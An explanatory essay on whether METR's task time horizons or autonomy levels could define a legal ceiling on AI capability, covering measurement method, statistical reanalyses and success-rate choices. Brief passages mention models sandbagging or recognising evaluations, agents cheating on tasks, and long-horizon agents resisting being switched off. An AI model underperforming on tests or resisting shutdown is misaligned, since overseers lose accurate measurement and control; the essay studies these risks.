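# Task time horizon and autonomy levels as measures for a limit on AI capability

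## Why a limit on AI capability needs a measure, and the two candidates

A capability ceiling is a limit on how capable AI systems may become, expressed in a quantity that people can measure. Its proponents fear that AI systems are gaining capability faster than researchers are learning to make them safe. They want to keep capability at a fixed level while alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, catches up. People must choose what to measure before they can write such a limit or judge whether a new model exceeds it.

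Two candidate measures come from research on AI agents, which are models that use software tools and work through a task in steps. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. An autonomy level grades how much an agent does without a human deciding, approving or watching.

### What a ceiling near human level would buy

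The plan to stop at about human level rests on two claims: that AI is not catastrophically dangerous until it has passed that level, and that AI at that level will help with safety research. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) reports these claims but disputes the plan. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, develops the second claim in *AI for AI safety*. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough, given the countermeasures in place, to disempower humanity. A ceiling would keep the world in that sweet spot for longer. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that the time matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work, because developers need enough of it at every stage to make the next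 generation safe.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by the company's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, made a related proposal to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman added that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. The limits could therefore be some way above human level, and they would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

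Dickens thinks human level is a bad place to stop. AI that can do most jobs is worth a great deal of money, so the temptation to continue will be strongest just when the pause is due. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and probably by more, since capability gains are easier to measure and AI tends to be good at what is easy to measure. He concedes that if AI takes people's jobs, public anger may create the political will that is missing now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also favours stopping early, before anyone has trained a dangerous system.

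These are serious objections to the timing. An immediate halt also has a practical advantage, because it needs a date, while a higher limit needs a measure of capability that rivals can check on each other. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries, in which the risk of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects the other to rush has a strong reason to rush as well, but one that expects the other to hold back may do best to hold back too. Their choices therefore depend heavily on what each can know about the other. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI already complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards.

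Chips are easier to count than abilities, but a fixed cap on training computation would allow more capable systems over time if training keeps getting more efficient. *An International Agreement* cites a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for two years, the cap would then allow systems that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. A computing limit can help enforce a ceiling on capability, but someone still has to define the level of capability at which the ceiling is set.

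### Why "human level" does not yet name a limit

AI systems have a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. In November 2026, OpenAI published an example from its research staff's use of coding agents, which covers work inside one company and mostly one profession. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring the training of models and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and evaluation and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

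GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same month, shows the pattern in a single product. The newsletter author Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

Suppose a treaty forbids AI "above human level". On a strict reading, a system breaks the treaty once it beats the best people at even one important kind of work. The treaty may then already be broken, since Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. (Brown was promoting a product, but the claim isn't outlandish.) On a lax reading, a system breaks the treaty only once it has passed people at everything. That would permit a system far better than any human at breaking into computers, as long as people were still better at something else,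 such as understanding what users mean. Dickens's working definition, an AI that can do most jobs as well as or better than skilled humans, falls between these readings, and its meaning depends on which jobs count and how much weight each gets.

The limit also cannot rely on a clear moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that there will be no discrete "AGI moment" and links this to the uneven abilities of frontier systems. It is an open question whether the unevenness will last, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) asks whether it is a fundamental property of AI or an artefact of comparing machines with people. A better scale might remove it if it is an artefact, but if it is fundamental, any single number will hide some of the variation between abilities.

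OpenAI's candidate for the number is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text held back from its training, with lower scores being better. Pachocki reports that on OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.7 but says he does not know what they will be. He also acknowledges that developers use different test data, and that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, greatly adds to its abilities without improving the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still calls it a good candidate for one tracking measure. But PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches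 Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki has set no first limit, and it is hard to see how a legislator would pick one without knowing what a system at a given score, such as 0.7, can do.

### Hours of work and freedom from supervision

Task length does much better in that respect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time the people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in 2025, a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, which means METR predicts that the agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. Everyone knows roughly how much work two hours or a week is. The unit also puts tasks with quite different content on one scale, and it already compares agents with people,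 which is useful for anyone who wants a limit at human level.

Autonomy is an appealing measure because people who worry about losing control of AI worry about what it does when nobody is checking, and an autonomy level seems to describe that. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recalls that in 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested a red line: no AI should be "able to improve itself or other AI systems" unless humans explicitly approve and take part. The paper adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The word "able" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to what the system has the skill to do or to what its operators let it do.

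*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. If autonomy and capability can be separated in this way, a limit on autonomy could leave skill (what a model can do when asked and helped) untouched, and society could keep most of the benefit. A limit on time horizon can't do this, because time horizon is a measure of skill.

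### One agent, four quantities

In public discussion, people often confuse the time horizon with other things that could also be described as "how long an AI can work". Suppose a company has an agent that looks after its payroll software, and asks it to move the salary records to a new database, a job that would take a skilled engineer eight hours.

An agent's *time horizon* describes the hardest work it can be expected to do. If its 50% horizon is eight hours, it has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, provided the task resembles those used to measure the horizon.

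Its *running time* is how long it actually works. Finishing in ninety minutes would be ordinary, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Running time can also be far longer than the horizon. If the company gives the agent a thousand separate one-hour repairs in a row, it may run for weeks, but its horizon stays at eight hours. METR treats such a series as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because one could split it among many workers.

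Its *planning horizon* is how far into the future the consequences it optimises for extend. On Tuesday it is trying to make the records match by the end of the job, so its planning horizon is measured in hours. If the company had trained it to minimise payroll errors over the coming year, its planning horizon would be a year, but the difficulty of the work it can do would be the same. The planning horizon is relevant to whether a system will resist interruption. An agent that optimises for next year's error count does worse on that count if someone switches it off tonight, while an agent that optimises only for the present job has much less at stake. Neither a time horizon nor an autonomy level measures the planning horizon directly.

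A model's *autonomy level* depends on how people supervise it. An agent has less autonomy when an engineer approves every change to the database before the agent makes it than when the engineer reads a log the next morning, even if the model and its time horizon are the same.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long agents can act autonomously. METR addresses this confusion, the most common one, in its list of frequently asked questions. *Levels of Autonomy* adds to the confusion by describing agents at its middle level as planning and acting over "extended time horizons", meaning long stretches of a workflow.

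OpenAI's figures show that agents' running time can grow much faster than their success rate on tasks of a given length. According to the iXBT report, the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in the autumn. Their running time grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, which increases running time even if no agent becomes more skilled. A ceiling on running time would therefore restrict how much a company uses its agents, with little bearing on what they can do.

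### Five tests for the quantity

Neither candidate was invented to carry a legal limit. To do so, a quantity should pass five tests.

1. It rises with danger. If systems can become much more dangerous while the number stays flat, the ceiling protects nobody, and if the number climbs for harmless systems, the ceiling stops useful work. Autonomy taken alone is in trouble here. *Levels of Autonomy* imagines an agent that can use nothing but a calculator and runs all day without supervision; it is highly autonomous and about as threatening as a spreadsheet. Time horizon has the better claim, since an attack that would take an expert a week is usually worse than one that takes an hour, though a long horizon in bookkeeping would not frighten anyone.

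2. People can measure it before harm is done. *An International Agreement* denies that the field has reliable methods for predicting when dangerous capabilities will appear, and concludes that the stop must come before training. METR can test a model before its release, and a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, but the model has to exist first. That is early enough if the danger lies in release and too late if it lies in training or in use inside the company.

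3. Its error is small against the margin, meaning the distance between the ceiling and the point where serious harm becomes likely. If the ceiling stands at 16 hours and the danger begins at 32, a measurement that may be wrong by a factor of three is useless. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added much longer tasks, yet Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

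4. It is hard to understate on purpose. A developer close to the ceiling stands to lose a fortune by crossing it on paper, and could test its model with poor tools or too small a budget. The model may be a problem as well. Pachocki expects further increases in evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is under test, and Mowshowitz names sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among his worries about Astra.

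5. It covers the kinds of work that matter. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its update of November 2026 added tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, reports Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

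The fifth test has drawn the sharpest public criticism of time horizons. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart measures performance on benchmarks, and that real work is messier. He finds that the length of task agents could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. This is good evidence against using the chart to forecast which jobs AI will take over, but weaker evidence against using time horizons to set a ceiling on capability. Breaking into a computer system has a clear mark of success, much like the tasks METR already uses, so a horizon that overstates an agent's usefulness in an office may still be a fair guide to the harm it could do.

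## How a model's time horizon is measured

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced METR's method, which is adapted from human psychometric tests. If an examiner knows how hard each question is, they can rate a candidate by the difficulty at which the candidate gets half the questions right. Test designers normally estimate a question's difficulty from candidates' answers, but METR uses the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. This gives the time horizon a unit that is easy to understand, but it also causes many of the problems with using the time horizon to write a limit.

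### Putting a time on a task

A task consists of written instructions, a place to submit a solution, and a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues give examples of different lengths. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data between two formats, using only examples to work out the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trades run thirty times faster.

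METR pays people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. The pass mark for its eight-hour machine-learning tasks is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If three people finish in 32, 64 and 128 minutes and a fourth gives up, the human time is 64 minutes. The ordinary average would be about 75 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest time.

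The testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended leading universities. These contractors start each task knowing only what the instructions tell them about it. They lack the familiarity that an engineer gains from maintaining a company's payroll software for years, such as knowing where the salary records are and what tends to break. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

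On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. A limit set "at the level of a day's skilled work" is therefore ambiguous unless its author specifies which workers are meant.

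Dropping the failures makes METR's human times too short, and its horizons too low, if the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. Kwa and colleagues report that only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on the suites that contain the longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler also suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger testers, but lacks the data to check.

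In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls the sample of people who timed the tasks exceedingly small and biased, and says that METR drew it from its own peers. He has a point about the size, since a task typically gets only about four attempts. The bias matters less, because a regulator can accept unusual testers as long as the same sort of people time the tasks every year.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026, sometimes because too few people had succeeded. For those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long people would take. The gaps are worst among the longest tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A limit of a day or a week would fall in this range, where most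 human times are estimates.

### From runs to a horizon

To test a model, METR first gives it a scaffold, the software that supplies tools and lets the model work in steps. It tries the resulting agent on a small practice set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts each task in a larger test set six times (about eight in the original study), within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. METR checks the runs for cheating before it counts the successes.

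METR then fits a curve to the results. Let *t* be the human time of a task and *p* the agent's probability of success. In its simplest form the curve is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *a* reflects the agent's general strength, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon, success and failure are equally likely, so the log-odds are zero. This gives log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*, so the horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*.

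An invented agent with five tasks shows the calculation. The agent attempts each task six times.

| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Successes in six runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 6 | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 5 | 91% |
| 1 hour 4 minutes | 6 | 4 | 58% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 8 | 1 | 16% |
| 17 hours 4 minutes | 10 | 0 | 3% |

The curve that makes these results most probable has *a* = 6.25 and *b* = 0.986. Dividing *a* by *b* gives 6.34, and 2 to the power 6.34 is about 81, so the agent's 50% horizon is about 81 minutes. METR reads the horizon off the curve, so it doesn't have to match the length of any task, and none of the five tasks takes 81 minutes. The very short and very long tasks help determine the horizon even though the agent's results on them were fairly predictable.

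If every tester had taken twice as long, each entry in the second column would rise by one and the fitted horizon would double to 162 minutes, even though the agent's performance had not changed. If insiders five times as fast as these testers had set the times, the same agent would have a horizon of 16 minutes. Any consistent slowness or haste in the human timings therefore changes the horizon by the same factor. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between testers would raise or lower METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3.

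METR's actual calculation also weights the tasks, which come in families of related problems. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine then counts three times as much as a standalone task, instead of nine times. METR also used regularisation, a penalty on extreme values of the fitted numbers, but made a mistake in it. According to METR (2026), correcting the mistake lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

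The scaffold affects the result too. When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks under both the old and new systems. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly better under the old system, which METR takes as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes in the old system and 78 in the new. A time horizon therefore describes a model used with a particular scaffold, and a limit based on it has to specify both.

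### Which tasks go into the number

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software and related fields, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. The remaining 66, which METR calls software atomic actions, are single steps that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them to also measure models from before 2023, which could complete almost none of the longer tasks.

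Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 version, has 228 tasks in 79 families. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description had confused people, an agent could cheat, or the scoring program had errors. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

These repairs changed the measurements a good deal. METR put GPT-5's horizon at roughly two and a quarter hours on the original suite and 214 minutes on the new one, an increase of 55%. The horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A ceiling of two and a half hours would have permitted GPT-5 under the old suite and forbidden it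 under the new one. Anyone who writes a limit in hours therefore has to name the version of the suite and decide in advance what happens to the limit when METR replaces that version.

METR had to replace its task suite again within the year. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so it needed much longer ones to keep up with the models. It added these on 20 November 2026 in the TH2 suite, along with some tasks that Newsroom America describes as more open-ended.

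Evaluators can measure stronger agents with longer tasks, but timing people on those tasks is expensive. The human attempts in the original study totalled 2,529 hours. If METR wanted four attempts at each of thirty tasks that take a 40-hour working week, it would need 4,800 hours of skilled labour, nearly twice as much. If people failed as often as they did on the earlier tasks, half of those hours would produce no usable time. Evaluators understandably fall back on estimates. A state that wanted to enforce a ceiling measured in weeks could pay for the timings, and probably should, because the cost is tiny compared with that of training a frontier model.

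### Whether difficulty rises evenly with time

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time lowers the agent's log-odds of success by the same amount, so going from two minutes to four lowers them as much as going from two hours to four. This assumption matters a great deal for a limit. Decent evidence supports it across the whole suite. Kwa and colleagues found that average success across models fell steadily as the logarithm of human time rose, and that human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success. However, they also found that success jumps between the atomic actions, which all take under a minute, and the HCAST tasks above a minute.

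METR (2026) wrote that a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, would be better than its two-number formula. It kept the formula partly to make the method easy to understand. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced the formula's straight line with a spline, using METR's data for 26 AI models and the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. All the models share this spline, which can rise at different speeds in different places but never fall.

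The statisticians' fuller version uses item-response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates candidates' abilities and questions' difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. They estimate each task's difficulty for AI from the successes and failures of every model that tried it. Human time predicts that difficulty but doesn't fully determine it, so a task can be harder or easier than others of the same length. The statisticians can then plot difficulty against human time to see the shape of the relationship.

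The relation is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that they had not just fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves on four, and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. Both of their spline versions predicted better than the straight line on all twelve scoring measures. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the case for the splines depends on the pooled results. The gains came largely from models with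 horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the straight line and the splines nearly coincide.

A limit of ten minutes would fall in the middle of the flat stretch. If difficulty there rose a quarter as fast per doubling of task length as it does elsewhere, an improvement that would take one model's horizon from four hours to eight would take another's from two minutes to about half an hour. The second model would pass the limit after a modest gain in ability. A small error in its success rates could also put it past the limit, because a slight rise or fall in a nearly level curve moves the crossing point a long way. This may be part of why GPT-4's horizon more than halved when METR changed its tasks. The safety margin would be misleading too. Someone who set the limit at five minutes because danger began at 20 would think the margin was fourfold,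 when models with those two horizons would hardly differ in ability.

Frontier models passed ten minutes long ago, so nobody is likely to propose a ceiling there now, but the curve of task difficulty against human time may also have flat stretches further up. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the straight line, and they sketch a hypothetical curve that flattens again beyond one day. Their paper appeared in October 2026, before METR added its longer tasks, so it doesn't show whether TH2 has such a stretch. But the break that Kwa and colleagues saw was where one collection of tasks gave way to another, and TH2 introduces another such boundary in the range where a ceiling might plausibly be set. Anyone setting a limit of, say, 40 hours should first plot difficulty against human time on both sides of it and, if the curve is flat there, move the limit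 to where it is steep.

In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that makes no reference to time. After rescaling, those scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's figure thus appears to be a good measure of ability on these tasks, even where it misstates the number of hours. A ceiling could use the ability score instead and avoid the flat stretch. But it would then lack a readable unit like hours, and a legislator would have the same trouble with it as with OpenAI's perplexity score.

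### What an even chance amounts to

An agent at its 50% horizon may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found this pattern for GPT-5 on tasks near the model's original horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of the tasks.

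In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that the model either always passed or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. The share would have been about 60% if a model's runs on a task had been independent, with the success rates given by the fitted curve. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and an evaluator who wants a more precise horizon would do better to spend money on new tasks than on more runs.

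This matters more for a limit, because an agent that fails at half of the tasks at its horizon could still do a lot of damage. An agent like GPT-5 is entirely reliable at a third of the tasks near its horizon, and the horizon doesn't show which third. If breaking into a certain kind of computer system is one of those tasks, the agent will succeed on every attempt. It may also be reliable at some tasks well above its horizon. The ceiling would limit only what the agent can do on average over METR's tasks, so finding out whether it can carry out a particular attack requires testing that attack directly.

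## Choosing the success rate that the limit refers to

A limit of eight hours is incomplete without a success rate, because an agent's time horizon gets shorter as the required success rate rises. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours would exceed an eight-hour limit set at the 50% rate but not one set at 80%.

The forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* (2026) says that the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses METR's data at the 80% rate, and describes that rate as more conservative. The rate is conservative for estimating how useful agents are, but lenient for limiting how dangerous they are, unless the number of hours is lowered to match.

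### One model, many horizons

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that year, to its chart. METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, because its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This figure is second-hand but plausible, because 16 hours is 5.2 times as long, and Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six in earlier models.

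Two points determine METR's curve, in which the log-odds of success fall by *b* each time the task length doubles. The log-odds are 0 at a success rate of 50% and ln 4, or 1.386, at 80%. The task length doubles 2.37 times between 3 hours 6 minutes (80% success) and 16 hours (50% success), so *b* is 1.386 / 2.37, or about 0.585.

The horizon at any other success rate can be calculated from that slope and the 50% horizon. At a 10% success rate, the log-odds are ln(1/9), or −2.197, so the task length has to double 2.197 / 0.585 = 3.75 times from the 50% horizon. This multiplies 16 hours by about 13.5 and gives 216 hours. At 99%, the log-odds are ln 99, or 4.595, so the 50% horizon has to be halved 7.85 times, which gives about 4 minutes.

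Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simpler conversion in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves each time the task length grows by one 50% horizon. If Mythos succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, it would succeed at a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. The horizon at a success rate *p* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(*p*) / ln(0.5), which is 3.32 for a rate of 10% and 0.0145 for 99%.

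| Success rate | METR's curve | Ord's constant hazard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 minutes | 14 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes reported |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | Lower bound |
| 10% | 216 hours | 53 hours | Extrapolation |

The two methods disagree by a factor of four at a 10% success rate, with one giving a little over one working week and the other more than five. No measurement shows which is right, since even 53 hours was far beyond the task lengths that METR trusted in May. Within the measured range, METR's curve fits better. Ord's formula always puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas the measured ratio is usually between a quarter and a sixth.

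METR's curve is very sensitive to its inputs, though. If Mythos's true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% figure were right, the 10% horizon would be about 615 hours, nearly three times what the estimated 50% horizon implies.

The choice of rate matters mainly because models have different slopes. If all slopes were the same, an author could convert a limit at one rate into an equivalent limit at another. Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, but the first has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and the second has one of 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's curve gives the first a 10% horizon of 144 hours and the second one of 274 hours. A limit of three hours at the 80% rate would forbid the first model and permit the second, although the second is more likely to complete a very long task. Real models differ in this way too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a February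 2026 post, Ord remarks that Claude Opus 4.5 had a great 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon.

### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

Ord's conversion comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. A *hazard* is the chance that something that has not yet failed will fail in the next moment. Ord argued for a constant hazard on the grounds that a long task is a chain of steps, all of which the agent must get right. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work cannot necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's part, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

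Ord also noticed that people seem to do better on longer tasks than a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, human testers succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would lower that to about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures may mix strong testers with weak ones.

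By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the agents, concluding from Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape number to Ord's model. The hazard is constant if the number is one, falls during the task if it is below one, and rises if it is above. Hamilton's estimates were below one for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, against 0.37 for people. Success rates at OpenAI also fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, where a constant hazard would give about 21% for the longer tasks.

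For Mythos, a Weibull curve through the same two points gives a 10% horizon of 91 hours and a 99% horizon of 2 minutes. Ord reports that the gap between the two types of curve at 99% can be much wider, with Hamilton's Weibull fit giving a horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR's curve fitted the data slightly better, but Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before seeing the data. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

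Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a horizon curve cannot establish whether the hazard really falls within a task, because it compares different tasks and does not track the agent's progress through any one of them. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds at 38% of four-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same on all tasks, the agent would succeed at 15% of eight-hour tasks (38% squared), but it succeeds at 25%. The hazard appears to fall, even though it is constant on every task, because nearly all the agent's successes at eight hours come from the easier kind.

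Statisticians have long known about this effect, and Ord raised it in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao adds a quick check for METR's curve. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Mythos's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so its curve is compatible with all three.

Repeated runs of the same task do contain the missing information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding in both of two runs of a four-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at an eight-hour task of the same kind, because the agent faces eight hours of risk either way. The agent in the example has a 25% chance of each. If the hazard fell during a task, two runs would be harder than one run of double the length, because the agent would have to get through the risky opening twice. If the hazard rose,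 two runs would be easier.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the original data, he found evidence of a rising hazard for the five strongest models, even when he compared only runs launched at different times. The newer data are less clear. Five strong models allowed the same comparison, and three of them showed evidence of a rising hazard, but when he kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of ten models did.

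The test also relies on assumptions that nobody can check with these data, such as that short tasks vary in difficulty as much as long ones. Even a clear result could mean that difficulty for AI rises faster than the time humans need, without any change in the risk of failure during a run. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

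Whoever writes a limit can convert between success rates using only the overall curve, without knowing how the hazard changes within a task. The hazard matters, however, for judging teams of agents. The forum post *On Economics of ASI Agents* argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high early rate of failure. This would give a regulator less reason to worry about groups of agents that are each under the limit, but it assumes that the hazard falls within a task, which Zhao's results do not support.

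### Whether 50% is too low a bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the 50% rate in May 2026, after METR's result for Mythos alarmed many people online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that reliability has been the central problem of generative AI and that a graph based on only 50% success does not address it. He points out that there are no data for 95% or 99%. He also rejects the claim that METR's tests had become too easy for Mythos, because many tasks would still be too hard for it if METR required 80% success.

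Marcus is right that a company cannot accept failure half the time from an agent that moves its salary records without anyone checking the result. But agents tend to fail on the same tasks each time, which weakens his objection somewhat. Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average across models, that length was only about 2.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A company that finds out which tasks its agent can do may therefore get fairly dependable work on those tasks.

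Horizons at higher success rates are hard to measure. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. By the estimates above, Mythos's 99% horizon is between 2 and 14 minutes. That range is in or at the edge of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where horizons are least reliable.

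Faulty tasks would also distort a 99% horizon far more than a 50% horizon. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 2% of tasks, a perfect agent scores 98% and has no 99% horizon, while its 50% horizon would hardly change. In a hundred attempts, an agent with a true success rate of 99% fails once on average and one with a rate of 98% fails twice, so chance could easily reverse their ranking. Kwa and colleagues did not think they could measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

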